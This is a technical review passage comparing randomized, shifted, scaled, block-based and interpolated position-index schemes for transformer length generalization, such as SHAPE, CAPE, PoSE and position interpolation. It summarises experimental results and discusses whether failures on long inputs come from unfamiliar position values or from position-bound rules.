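Drawing a set of integers at random is one of several ways to give a short training sequence large position indices. A simpler way is to add the same random number to every index. Other methods stretch the numbering, make it jump at one point, or use real numbers instead of integers. Some of these methods train the model on large indices but not on large distances between them, while others do both. They also differ in how closely the gaps between neighboring indices in training match those at test time.

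The table shows how each method numbers the same eight tokens, for a network that trains on eight-token sequences and must later handle 32-token ones. The shift k and the jump u are random whole numbers from 0 to 24.

| Method | Index of token j | One possible draw | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary numbering | j | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| Random shift | j + k | 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20, 21 | 7 |
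| Shift, jitter and scaling | λ(j − 4.5 + Δ + ε_j) | −2.4, −1.4, 1.2, 2.2, 5.4, 7.8, 8.8, 10.4 | 16 |
| Two blocks | j in the first block, j + u in the second | 1, 2, 3, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 | 31 |
| Random integers | j-th smallest of 8 integers from 1 to 32 | 3, 4, 9, 15, 16, 22, 27, 30 | 31 |
| Random real numbers | 32 times the j-th smallest of 8 numbers from [0, 1) | 2.2, 5.9, 6.4, 13.0, 17.7, 21.3, 28.6, 30.1 | just under 32 |

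### Random shifts

*SHAPE* (Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021) trained translation networks with a sinusoidal encoding. To make the networks rely on the distances between tokens instead of their absolute indices, it added a random whole number from 0 to 500 to all the indices of each training sequence, drawing a new number every time. It used ordinary numbering at test time.

To check whether this worked, they joined ten neighbouring sentences into one long input and trained networks to translate all ten. They then moved the first sentence to the end and scored its translation again using BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The score fell by 8.07 points with ordinary numbering (from 28.81 to 20.74), but by only 1.45 with random shifts (from 28.51 to 27.06).

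The larger drop apparently occurred because the ordinary network had learned to translate a sentence only at a particular place. Unfamiliar indices can't explain it, since the rearranged input was no longer than before and its sentences came from the training data. Random shifts can therefore help even when every index is familiar. They also raised the translation score on new ten-sentence inputs from 38.23 to 39.09, and helped most with rare words, which occur at few places in the training data.

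In a separate experiment on longer inputs, the researchers removed every training pair with a sentence of more than 50 tokens but kept longer sentences in the test set.

| Training sentences | Ordinary | Random shift | Relative encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lengths | 30.46 | 30.49 | 30.54 |
| Up to 50 tokens | 29.22 | 29.80 | 29.86 |

The shift made almost no difference when training included all lengths and added about 0.6 points when it didn't. This fits the hypothesis that unfamiliar indices cause some of the errors on long sentences, though the effect is small. The relative encoding did equally well but ran about 8% more slowly.

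Shifting a sequence doesn't expose the model to longer distances between tokens. A shift can move the first and last tokens of a 50-token sentence to indices 401 and 450, but they are still 49 apart, whereas the ends of a 200-token sentence are 199 apart. For RoPE and other encodings in which position affects attention scores only through distance, shifting a whole sequence has no effect.

This probably matters less in translation, where most words depend on nearby ones, than in copying or reversing, where the relevant token can be at the other end of the input. Cho and colleagues found that networks with only a random starting index failed to copy or reverse strings even slightly longer than those in training. *Universal Transformers* (2018) reports better results for a network that applies the same layer repeatedly. The network was trained with random starts on strings of 40 digits and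 tested on strings of 400. It got 96% of the digits but only 46% of whole strings right when reversing, and 91% of the digits but only 35% of whole strings right when copying. On addition, it got 34% of the digits and 2% of the sums right. The repeated layer may account for much of its success at reversing and copying.

### Jitter and scaling

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *CAPE*, added two more kinds of randomness. For a sequence with mean position $\bar{\jmath}$, the index of token j is

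$$i_j=\lambda\left(j-\bar{\jmath}+\Delta+\varepsilon_j\right).$$

The shift Δ and the scale λ are the same for the whole sequence, while the jitter $\varepsilon_j$ is different for each token. In translation, the jitter stays between −0.5 and 0.5, which keeps the tokens in order. The logarithm of λ is uniform between $-\log\lambda_{max}$ and $\log\lambda_{max}$, so the method shrinks distances as often as it stretches them. At test time, the method only subtracts the mean position.

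With $\lambda_{max}=2$, the network trains on distances up to about twice the usual maximum. The gaps between neighbouring tokens vary between 0 and 4, so the network can't rely on them being exactly one unit. Both ranges are much narrower than with randomized integer positions.

CAPE's benefits depended on the task. In speech recognition, where positions are times in seconds, networks trained on talks did better with CAPE than with learned absolute or relative encodings when recordings were longer than 20 seconds. On shorter recordings, the three were about equal. In translation, the researchers joined sentences into inputs of over 300 tokens. Beyond position 200, networks predicted the next word best with relative encodings. CAPE did better than the other absolute encodings and roughly matched the relative one for English to French.

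For images, the coordinates run from −1 to 1 at every resolution, so a larger image has more closely spaced positions but no coordinates outside that range. A network trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels was up to 25% more accurate at 672 by 672 with CAPE than with a learned encoding. Large vision models still use random scaling. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters whose coordinates are multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 during training.

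Language models can use the same kind of randomness with RoPE. *E^2-LLM* (2024) describes fine-tuning with random scales and offsets. Kubo, Sun and Tang (2026), in *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models*, trained a network that turns audio into keys and values for a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The key for audio frame t gets the index

$$t_0+\tau+\kappa t,$$

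where $t_0$ is the usual starting index, τ is a random whole number from 0 to 256 and κ is a random factor between 0.75 and 1.5. Because the formula applies only to the audio keys, the offset can change their distance from the text, which a shift of the whole sequence can't do.

The training recordings lasted at most 25 seconds. On 86 longer recordings, the word error rate fell from 120.68% to 10.49% with the random offset and scale. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. Adjusting the initial size of the keys and values lowered the rate further, to 4.70%.

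Much of the improvement could come from training on larger positions, since scaling by 1.5 gives a 25-second recording the position range of a 37.5-second one. But the random offset and scale also reduced errors at ordinary lengths, for example from 5.68% to 2.13% on one standard test set, so the method seems to improve training more generally.

### Squeezing long inputs into the old range

Position interpolation takes the opposite approach. Instead of giving short sequences large indices, it gives long sequences small ones. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, replaced index m with

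$$m\,\frac{N}{M}.$$

In the example with N = 8 and M = 32, the first eight tokens of a long input get the indices 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and so on up to 2, and the last token gets index 8. No distance exceeds the old maximum, but neighbouring tokens are only a quarter of a unit apart.

Chen and colleagues explain why this should be safer than using new indices. For a given query and key, the RoPE score at distance s is a sum of waves,

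$$a(s)=\mathrm{Re}\sum_r h_r\,e^{\mathrm{i}s\theta_r},$$

where the coefficients $h_r$ depend on the query and key. Training can make the waves nearly cancel at every distance it covers without making them cancel at larger ones. The researchers fitted a sum of this kind to random points at distances from 0 to 2,048. It stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range but exceeded 8,000 outside it.

The waves can change only a little between two neighbouring whole-number distances, so the score there can differ from a straight line between the two known values by at most $d_h\max_r|h_r|/(32\ln 10000)$, where $d_h$ is the head size. This limit is about 600 times smaller than the known limit on scores at new distances. Both are worst-case limits, and the fitted curve did not come from a trained model, so the analysis shows only that large errors are possible.

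LLaMA-7B, a language model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, had a perplexity of 7.20 on books at that length and over 1,000 at 4,096 tokens. Interpolating its position indices for 8,192 tokens kept perplexity below 20 even without further training. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on long inputs, perplexity at 8,192 tokens was 6.95. Fine-tuning without interpolation reached only 7.69 after 10,000 steps.

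Some interpolation methods work without any training, which is why Zhao and colleagues consider them more attractive than randomized positions. But fine-tuning improves the results considerably, and Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning method requires sequences of the full target length.

### Blocks with one jump

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *PoSE*, avoided this cost by splitting a short training sequence into two blocks at a random point and making the numbering jump between them. If the first block has l tokens, the indices are

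$$i_j=\begin{cases}j & j\le l\\ j+u & j>l,\end{cases}$$

where u is a random whole number from 0 to M − N. Both l and u change with every training example. Across many examples, this covers every distance up to M − 1, yet all the gaps in a sequence are 1 except for the one between the blocks.

The researchers extended LLaMA-7B's context window from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens and compared this method with fully random integers and with training on full-length inputs. They fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps with linear interpolation, which divides every index by 8, and tested it using ordinary numbering with the same interpolation. The table gives perplexity on long US government reports.

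| Method | 2k tokens | 4k | 8k | 16k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.74 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Interpolation without fine-tuning | 43.80 | 43.35 | 45.89 | 54.33 |
| Fully random integers | 11.63 | 11.17 | 11.54 | 15.16 |
| Two blocks (PoSE) | 4.84 | 4.68 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Full-length training | 4.87 | 4.70 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

At 16,384 tokens, PoSE came within 0.01 of the perplexity of full-length training, although its training inputs were an eighth as long. Fully random integer positions did much worse, even on short inputs. Their perplexity was 11.63 at 2,048 tokens, so most of the problem is a loss of ordinary language ability. When the target length was 32,768 tokens, their perplexity was between 91 and 98 at every length tested, compared with 4.64 to 4.91 for PoSE.

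Better coverage of long distances doesn't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a randomly numbered training example contains almost every distance up to the target length. With two blocks, a typical long distance appears in only about one example in seven. Using three blocks instead of two improved perplexity very slightly, while using 2,048 blocks, which is the same as fully random integers, made it much worse.

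It also made little difference whether the text jumped along with the indices. Perplexity at 16,384 tokens was 4.60 when the second block came from correspondingly later in the document, and 4.68 when it directly continued the text of the first block. In the second case, two adjacent words had distant indices, but one wrong gap in about 2,000 evidently does little harm.

Zhu and colleagues also hid a five-digit number in a long text and asked the models to retrieve it. With PoSE, accuracy was at least 90% up to the target length. With fully random integers, it quickly fell to zero beyond 2,048 tokens, even though perplexity barely changed between 2,048 and 8,192. Steady perplexity therefore doesn't show that a model can use the distant part of its input.

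Zhu and colleagues combined PoSE with YaRN to extend the model to 131,072 tokens while still training on 2,048. But the model's perplexity on books rose from 9.32 at about 32,000 tokens to 11.33 at the full length, so the additional text did not improve its predictions.

### What random gaps disrupt in a pretrained model

A pretrained language model has learned that neighbouring tokens are one unit apart. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes heads in Gemma 7B that always attend to the previous token or the current one. These heads rely mostly on RoPE's fastest rotations, which change most between neighbouring tokens. In ordinary numbering, the fastest rotation is 57 degrees per token.

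Random integers make this angle unpredictable. With 2,048 tokens and a range of 16,384, the mean gap is 8 and only 12.5% of gaps equal 1. After interpolation, the fastest pair still turns 57 degrees between neighbours on average, but it turns 7 degrees when the gap is 1 and more than 150 degrees for about one gap in 14. A head can no longer use a fixed angle to find the previous token. Sequences of several tokens, such as the pieces of a long word, are affected even more, because four neighbouring tokens have consecutive indices only about 0.2% of the time.

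At test time, neighbouring positions are again 1 apart, so with interpolation the turn between them is always 7 degrees. PoSE trains the model on this spacing almost all the time, while random integers rarely produce it. Zhu and colleagues attribute PoSE's advantage to its resemblance to pretraining, but training on the test spacing may matter as much.

The row for interpolation without fine-tuning supports this explanation. At 2,048 tokens, the input length and every index are within the pretraining range, but perplexity still rises from 4.74 to 43.80, so the change in spacing is enough to do serious harm. Fine-tuning with random integers reverses part of this rise, and PoSE reverses nearly all of it.

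YaRN, which leaves the fast rotations almost unchanged, provides further evidence. Without fine-tuning, it gave a perplexity of 5.57 at 2,048 tokens and 5.83 at 16,384, compared with 43.80 and 54.33 for linear interpolation. YaRN also adjusts how sharply attention focuses, so the fast rotations may not explain the whole difference.

The table also helps explain why models fail on long inputs. At 16,384 tokens, interpolation reduces perplexity from over 1,000 to 54 without changing the text or the model's weights, so most of the original model's failure must come from its position values. However, familiar values alone don't guarantee good performance, as the results for fully random integers show.

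Random integers have done less badly in more recent experiments. Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which already supported 32,000 tokens, on short versions of two tasks. In BABILong, the model must combine three facts hidden in the text of a book, and in MRCR it must reproduce an earlier reply from a conversation. The table gives average scores for ranges of input length.

| Fine-tuning | BABILong, up to 8k | BABILong, 16k to 128k | MRCR, 8k to 128k | MRCR, 64k to 128k |
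|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 95.1 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 31.7 |
| PoSE | 92.4 | 78.1 | 47.2 | 37.5 |
| Random integers | 82.9 | 79.7 | 61.1 | 52.8 |
| Random integers with YaRN | 91.4 | 90.3 | 72.7 | 68.8 |

Random integers did better than PoSE on long inputs but worse on BABILong at the training lengths. The damage was much smaller than in the 2023 comparison, perhaps because the range grew gradually and never exceeded 16,000. On MRCR, this schedule kept the mean gap between neighbouring positions at about 1 to 4. PoSE used a fixed target of 32,000, so the comparison was not on equal terms.

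Ordinary fine-tuning had higher averages on long inputs than either method trained without YaRN. Its advantage disappeared on the longest inputs, which exceeded the model's original limit, but there it was also at a disadvantage because the other methods used YaRN at test time and it did not. Training with random integers and YaRN together gave the best results, which suggests that random gaps need not do lasting harm if the model is trained enough with the encoding used at test time.

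Work on block methods has continued. *An Efficient Recipe for Long Context Extension via Middle-Focused Positional Encoding* (2024) describes a method that tries to balance keeping position numbers continuous with covering new distances, and gives extra weight to the middle of the range. *EndPrompt* (2026) reports that its own method scored 76.03 on RULER, a long-context benchmark, while PoSE scored 78.91 and the two combined scored 79.44.

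### Blocks in networks trained from scratch

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, used two blocks with RoPE in networks trained from scratch. In one task, the network had to predict whether a few marked bits in a sequence included an odd or even number of ones. Networks trained on 20 to 50 tokens with at most eight marked bits were almost perfect on inputs of up to 500 tokens. Their accuracy fell quickly as the number of marked bits rose above eight, even on short inputs.

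The same paper gives a theoretical reason to vary the distances between blocks. It proves length generalization for a simplified model of attention in which each prediction depends on a few earlier tokens, as long as the distances between those tokens stay within the range found in short training sequences. Golowich and colleagues conjecture that PoSE removes this restriction, because it lets a short sequence contain long distances.

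On ordinary text, training with two blocks from the start worked poorly, so the researchers used ordinary positions for about the first 70% of training and blocks for the rest. The resulting model, trained on 64 tokens, had a perplexity of 14.74 on 128 tokens, close to the 14.49 of a model trained on 128. A network may need to learn the usual relations between neighbouring words before it can handle even one artificial jump in position.

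### Real-valued positions

Shimizu and colleagues replaced the random integers with real numbers in a method called Random Float Sampling. For a training sequence of n tokens, they draw n numbers independently and uniformly from [0, 1), sort them and multiply them by L, which is usually 1,000. At test time, token j of a sequence of length n gets the evenly spaced index

$$i_j=L\,\frac{2j-1}{2\max(n_{train},n)},$$

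where $n_{train}$ is the length used in training. The maximum in the denominator stops short test inputs from having much larger gaps than training inputs.

They trained 12-layer causal transformers on seven small tasks: copying different words, copying one repeated word, reversing, sorting, addition, finding the last digit of a sum, and turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Test inputs were up to about twice as long as training inputs. With a sinusoidal encoding, about 80% of copies were completely correct at twice the training length. Without a position encoding, accuracy was about 20% at one and a half times the training length.

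Copying a repeated word improved the most, followed by copying different words, reversing and sorting, where ordinary numbering hardly generalized. On addition, position interpolation without fine-tuning did slightly better. Real-valued positions also improved ALiBi on every task, but by less than they improved the sinusoidal encoding and RoPE.

The size of L made almost no difference to copying with RoPE. Accuracy on longer inputs was 83.4% for L = 10, 83.7% for L = 1,000 and 83.6% for L = 100,000. At L = 10, the fastest pair of dimensions turns less than twice over the whole range, whereas at L = 100,000 the slowest pair turns about five times. The network can apparently use whichever rotations suit the scale, provided that the scale is the same in training and testing.

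It matters much more that training and testing use similarly distributed indices. In the ablation described earlier, accuracy fell from 83.7% to zero when only the training indices clustered in the middle of the range.

The networks trained with random integers often did poorly after 40,000 steps. Shimizu and colleagues conclude that real numbers speed up learning, but it is hard to attribute the faster learning to the numbers themselves. When 40 tokens are assigned random integers from 1 to 512, the mean gap is 12.5, and rounding real numbers to the nearest integer would change such gaps only slightly. The two methods also used different ranges and different rules for test positions. The ablation did not include random integers with evenly spaced test positions, which would have separated these effects.

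Shimizu and colleagues also trained language models with about 100 million parameters and tested them on seven sets of commonsense questions. For each set, they made the context window as long as the median question, so half the questions were longer than the window. Average accuracy on these longer questions was 34.47% with ordinary RoPE and 35.78% with their method, while accuracy on the shorter ones hardly changed.

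This is weak evidence of better length generalization. WinoGrande and BoolQ, whose questions have only two possible answers, account for almost 90% of the gain. On WinoGrande, accuracy on the longer questions rose from 46.20% to 50.17%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell slightly on three of the other five question sets.

### Is there really no maximum length?

Because a range of real numbers, unlike a range of integers, has room for any number of tokens, Shimizu and colleagues say that the indices in their method place no intrinsic limit on context length. They acknowledge that performance still gets worse as inputs get longer.

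Both statements can be true because the formula keeps the position values similar to those seen in training, but not the spacing between them. In a 20-token training sequence, about 40% of the gaps are no larger than those in a 40-token test sequence. The share falls to about 10% for a 200-token test sequence and 1% for a 2,000-token one. All the gaps in the test sequence are also this small at once, which almost never happens in training. The network must also tell apart neighbours whose encodings become more alike as the sequence gets longer. Spacing may not be the only reason for the decline, since longer inputs bring other difficulties, such as attention dispersion.

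Once a sequence is longer than $n_{train}$, adding a token changes the index of every earlier token, so a language model that writes one token at a time would have to keep updating the position information in its stored keys. Choosing the final length in advance and spacing the indices accordingly would avoid this, but it would bring back a maximum length.

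## Separating unfamiliar positions from longer inputs

Training with randomized positions exposes the network to every position value that a long input will need. It also stops the network from learning a rule that works only at particular positions, because the indices change at every training step. Either effect could explain better results on long inputs.

Suppose a network is trained on inputs of 8 to 16 tokens to output the token two places before the last one. It could learn the general rule of looking two places back. It could also learn a position-bound rule made of nine separate pairings, such as looking at index 6 when the last index is 8 and at index 7 when it is 9. Both solutions are perfect at every training length. On an input of 17 tokens, the position-bound rule has no pairing to apply, but a network that learned the general rule can also fail if the encoding of index 17 leads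 it to the wrong token.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | General rule, misdirected by unfamiliar values | Position-bound rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short input with unfamiliar indices | fails | fails |
| Short input with familiar indices in a new arrangement | works | fails |
| Long input with only familiar position values | works | fails |
| Long input with new indices at test time, no retraining | recovers, if the new indices keep the distances and order that the rule needs | stays wrong |

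Testing short inputs with unfamiliar indices can show that these indices do harm even without extra length, but both explanations predict this. A more useful test gives a short input indices that were common in training but appeared at other places in the sequence. A model that has learned a general rule should handle them.

Success on long inputs is more informative than failure, because a network that has learned a general rule and receives familiar position values could still fail through attention dispersion. Changing the indices at test time also makes failure hard to interpret, since squeezing a long input into the old range changes the distances between tokens.

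### Short texts at familiar indices

In *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) shifted the positions of short texts by adding the same number to every token's index, leaving the text itself unchanged. They tested eleven pretrained language models with 123 million to 30 billion parameters: two versions of RoBERTa, two of BART, two of GPT-2 and five of OPT. All of them use a learned table of absolute position vectors.

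| Task | Models | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the grammatical sentence from a pair (67,000 pairs) | all four families | large losses, except in RoBERTa |
| Six reasoning and classification tasks, no examples in the prompt | OPT | sharp losses on five of the six |
| The same six tasks, five examples in the prompt | OPT | losses of 2% to 40% on most tasks |
| Three classification tasks after fine-tuning | all four families | losses when fine-tuning and testing used different shifts |

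For more than 70% of the grammar sentences, GPT-2's perplexity was lowest with no shift. Shifting hurt the performance of larger OPT models more than that of smaller ones. The effect was erratic, though. On a paraphrase task without examples, the largest OPT model did best with a shift of 300.

These losses can't come from position indices missing from training, because the shifts stayed inside each model's context window (about 512 tokens for RoBERTa, 1,024 for BART and GPT-2, and 2,048 for OPT). Pretraining packs many sentences into that window, so sentences had already started at positions throughout it. Translation quality dropped similarly when a sentence was moved to another place in a ten-sentence input.

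These results aren't quite clean evidence of a position-bound rule, because the tests also changed how many tokens came before a given index. A token with index 101 normally has a hundred tokens before it, but in these tests it had one or two. In a causal model, the mask lets the network estimate how many tokens came before, and that estimate now contradicts the index. Sinha and colleagues suspect a mismatch of this kind, which would also explain why RoBERTa, an encoder without a causal mask, was affected least. Scores rose when they kept the opening special token at its usual index and put a separator before the text, so the tokens before the text clearly affected the results.

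Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, avoided this problem by numbering positions in the ordinary way and moving the answer. In their task, a marker appears twice, and the network must output the token that followed it the first time. Each training sequence has ℓ random tokens before the first marker and another ℓ between the answer and the second marker, so the answer is at index ℓ + 2 and the second marker at 2ℓ + 3. A network can search for the earlier marker, or it can ignore the content and learn which answer index goes with each index of the second marker. The test sequences are no longer than those in training, but the first marker is in a different place.

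When ℓ was always 3, the trained weights contained a strong link from index 9 to index 5. When ℓ varied from 3 to 8, the links spread over six pairs of indices, each of them weaker, and the search by content became dominant. For a one-layer network trained with one large gradient step per weight matrix, Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on the ratio

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell},$$

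where $q_\ell$ is the probability of ℓ. This compares the strongest single link between indices with the search by content. It equals 1 when ℓ is always 3 and 0.27 when ℓ is spread evenly from 3 to 8. The network generalizes if R is below a threshold, which shrinks as the number of different markers grows. A three-layer network with ordinary training showed the same trend, with a less sharp transition.

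So transformers can learn rules tied to specific positions, and these rules fail even at lengths and indices seen in training. The theory also suggests why random numbering would suppress such rules. Random numbering spreads each match over very many index pairs, so the link between any one pair gets little training. This is an extrapolation, since Kawata and colleagues varied the sequences, not the numbering. They also used only absolute positions and left open which shortcuts relative encodings allow.

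### Longer inputs that are no harder

With RoPE, attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, so a network can't easily store links between particular indices. Even so, later tokens in a long sequence often depend on more of the earlier ones, so a network may fail on them because they are harder to produce, not because their positions are new. *Resonance RoPE* (Wang, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes in networks that use RoPE. Its benchmark, PosGen, makes every token equally hard to produce.

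In the simplest of its three subtasks, each token is the sum of the four before it, modulo 17. The sequence 3, 5, 2, 9 continues with 2 (19 minus 17), then 1, then 14. The calculation at token 250 is the same as at token 50. In another subtask, the sum uses the last three tokens and the first one. In the hardest, it uses the last three tokens and one at a distance that varies along the sequence.

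Wang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 64 tokens and measured accuracy at the new positions in sequences of 256 tokens. Guessing would score about 6%. The figures are means over five seeds.

| Encoding | Last four tokens | Last three and the first | Last three and one at a varying distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 65.3 | 69.6 | 18.0 |
| Resonance RoPE | 62.6 | 75.3 | 29.8 |
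| YaRN | 95.9 | 98.7 | 33.7 |
| Resonance YaRN | 98.3 | 99.6 | 48.5 |

In the first column, the network only needs tokens one to four places back, which are the most familiar distances. With plain RoPE, it still gets only 65% of the answers right. That is far above chance, so much of what it learned carries over to new positions. The network seems to have learned a general rule, but something interferes with it.

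A 256-token sequence has four times as many tokens competing for attention, as well as new positions, so the extra tokens could also contribute to the loss that Wang and colleagues attribute only to new positions. YaRN can't separate the two causes, because it sharpens attention as well as slowing the rotations. The Resonance variants provide better evidence. They round the period of each RoPE pair to a whole number of tokens, so the fastest pair repeats every 6 tokens instead of every 6.28 and has exactly the same angle at distance 70 as at distance 4. This raised accuracy in five of the six comparisons without changing the number of competing tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the exception to the slow pairs, which still reach new angles. Unfamiliar rotations therefore probably cause part of the loss, at least on the two harder subtasks.

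*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses a related design for tasks in which special address tokens name places in the input. Its longer test inputs contain more places but no new addresses. One of the encodings it compares treats all distances beyond 16 alike, so longer inputs add no new distances under that encoding either.

### New indices for a trained network

Each encoding in the PosGen comparison had its own training runs, so the networks may have learned different rules as well as receiving different position values. Changing the position indices after training avoids this problem because the weights stay the same.

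In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) trained a one-layer network to find the token a fixed number of places before the last. They trained it on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48. With a learned absolute encoding and a target two places back, accuracy at the longest lengths was about 8%, compared with 5% for guessing. They then tried three repairs without retraining: interpolating between the trained rows of the encoding table, giving all later tokens the last trained row, and rescaling the indices. Accuracy with these repairs was 5% to 6%.

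We can't tell from this test whether the network learned a position-bound rule or a general one, because either could fail when positions are distorted. If 48 tokens are squeezed into the range of 16 indices, neighbours are a third of a unit apart, so a network that looks two units back reaches six tokens back. If all later tokens share one row of the position table, the network can't tell their positions apart. Singh and colleagues attribute the failure to this distortion.

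The same network with RoPE was fully accurate at 48 tokens without any repair, although two thirds of the distances at that length are new. Unfamiliar distances evidently needn't reduce accuracy when the distance the task depends on is familiar. Singh and colleagues suggest that randomized positions help absolute encodings by training rows that would otherwise go untrained. That can't be the full explanation, because in Ruoss and colleagues' reversal experiment the learned encoding stayed near chance even after training had covered every row.

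Pretrained RoPE models handle new position indices much better. Even without fine-tuning, position interpolation restored most of the performance that LLaMA-7B lost on long inputs, which is hard to explain if the model had learned only rules tied to specific positions. The cause of the remaining error is unclear because interpolation also worsens performance at familiar lengths.

Chen and colleagues describe another sign that the underlying ability is intact. A model with a 2,048-token window can't answer a question at token 3,000 even if the evidence is at token 2,900, only 100 tokens away and well within the range the model can normally use. A likely cause is that the many tokens at unfamiliar distances get scores so large that they outweigh the score of the relevant token.

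Some later methods distort distances less. Self-Extend, from *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024), keeps the ordinary distances to the w nearest tokens and divides tokens farther away into groups of G, with one shared index per group. According to *LaMPE* (2025), this extends a window of n tokens to $(n-w)G+w$. With n = 4,096, w = 1,024 and G = 8, that is 25,600 tokens. Nearby tokens keep their order, but distant tokens in the same group can't be distinguished by position. *LLM Maybe LongLM* reports that the method extends the context effectively without tuning, which again suggests that the model had already learned a general rule and that unfamiliar distances had interfered with applying it.

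One can do something similar even in a model with no position encoding. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) finds that such models build position vectors internally, and that attention tends to collapse when these vectors leave the range seen in training. It proposes replacing them with interpolated vectors, also without training. This fits the looser form of the hypothesis, in which the unfamiliar values are internal signals.

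In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed the position encoding after pretraining. After a short recalibration at the original length, the models could handle longer contexts. Gelberg and colleagues conclude that relying too heavily on explicit positions prevents generalization. But the recalibration is also training, so the models may have learned a different rule during it.

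Small networks trained from scratch recover less well than pretrained models. Shimizu and colleagues found that interpolation without fine-tuning generalized worse on copying than random real-valued positions. Both methods keep the test indices within the trained range, but only the random positions vary the spacing during training, so staying within the trained range was not enough on this task.

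### Distances that the task never required

In Nevermann and Gros's delayed-copying experiment, the input length never changed, so ordinary training already included every index and distance in the test. Even RoPE, which did worst outside the trained delays of 15 to 25, encountered no new rotation angles. Only the need to retrieve text at delays outside that range was new. Searching for the control token that marks the text to be copied would have worked at any delay, but the networks evidently learned something narrower.

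The researchers widened the range of training delays in steps, from 0–5 to 0–50, and accuracy at untrained delays rose each time, though less than in proportion to the range. At least with ALiBi and NoPE, adding a second task of copying only the even numbers at delays of 45–55 improved ordinary copying around those delays but worsened it around 15–25.

Training covered every position value from the start, so exposure to those values can't explain these changes. The changes came from practice at using more distances. Randomized positions also provide this practice, because the distance between two tokens that a network must match changes with every draw. The figures come from the best of five runs, though the runs differed little. Small networks without a position encoding (NoPE) couldn't learn the task even at the trained delays, so NoPE's advantage depends on network size.

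### Changing the rule without changing the positions

In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) kept the positions unchanged and varied the constraints on what the network learns. They first trained transformers with 400 million parameters on 2,048-token inputs and tested them on longer ones throughout training. With weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, performance on long inputs peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked at 44,000 steps, and the score on the RULER benchmark was 55% higher.

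The range of positions in the training data was the same throughout, so the decline must come from what the network learned later. Vasylenko and colleagues call this overfitting to the training length.

Dropout, which sets random components of a vector to zero during training and scales up the rest, reduced length generalization. Most transformer implementations apply it before a normalization step that divides the vector by its size. Dropout inflates that size, so the next layer receives smaller average values in training than in testing. Moving dropout to just after the normalization removes this mismatch. The researchers think the usual placement explains why an earlier study of addition found that dropout harmed length generalization.

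They also continued training SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 4,096-token inputs. They limited its RoPE layers to a sliding window of 4,096 tokens and left its other layers without a position encoding. The table gives accuracy at finding one hidden item in a long text and on RULER as a whole. Dropout affected 30% of the components.

| Further training | One item, 8k tokens | One item, 256k | RULER, 4k | RULER, 8k |
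|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.5 |
| With weight decay | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.1 |
| No weight decay or dropout | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 1.1 |
| Dropout before normalization | 82.2 | 0.0 | 76.1 | 22.5 |
| Dropout after normalization | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.1 | 50.6 |
| Same, with variance correction | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 54.3 |

The sliding window kept every RoPE layer within the distances used in training, yet the model still scored zero at 8,000 tokens. Dropout raised the score to 100 without adding any new positions. Unfamiliar rotation angles therefore weren't the obstacle here. The layers without an encoding may still have produced unfamiliar internal signals on long inputs, and dropout may have made the model less sensitive to them. Dropout also lowered RULER scores at the training length by 6 to 9 points.

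The effect also appears in Mamba2, a recurrent model with neither position encodings nor attention. After further training with dropout on 2,000-token inputs, its score on the hidden-item test at 16,000 tokens rose from 0 to 100.

The kind of constraint matters. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that penalizing large query-key products might prevent extreme scores at new distances, and such a penalty did reduce the extremes in the curve they fitted to random points. Weight decay penalizes large weights, but it made length generalization worse in these experiments. In Singh and colleagues' network with learned absolute positions, it shrank the untrained rows towards zero and left accuracy near chance.

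### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The two explanations seem to hold for different networks. Pretrained RoPE models recover so much performance when only their position indices change that they must already have learned largely general rules. The failures at familiar positions occur mostly with learned absolute encodings and on narrow tasks that allow a shortcut. Ruoss and colleagues' networks fall in between. Their best encoding was relative, like RoPE, but their training strings came in only 40 lengths, few enough for the networks to memorize a separate set of distances for each.

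Missing Duplicate would be a good task for a direct test, because networks with randomized relative positions solve it completely. One could train four groups of networks on inputs of up to 40 tokens, varying the range of the indices and the number of different numberings separately, and then test all four on inputs of 500 tokens with indices drawn at random from 1 to 1000.

| Numbering in training | Indices from 1 to 80 | Indices from 1 to 1000 |
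|---|---|---|
| One fixed random numbering per length | should fail | succeeds if familiar values are enough |
| A new random numbering at every step | succeeds if a general rule is enough | should succeed |

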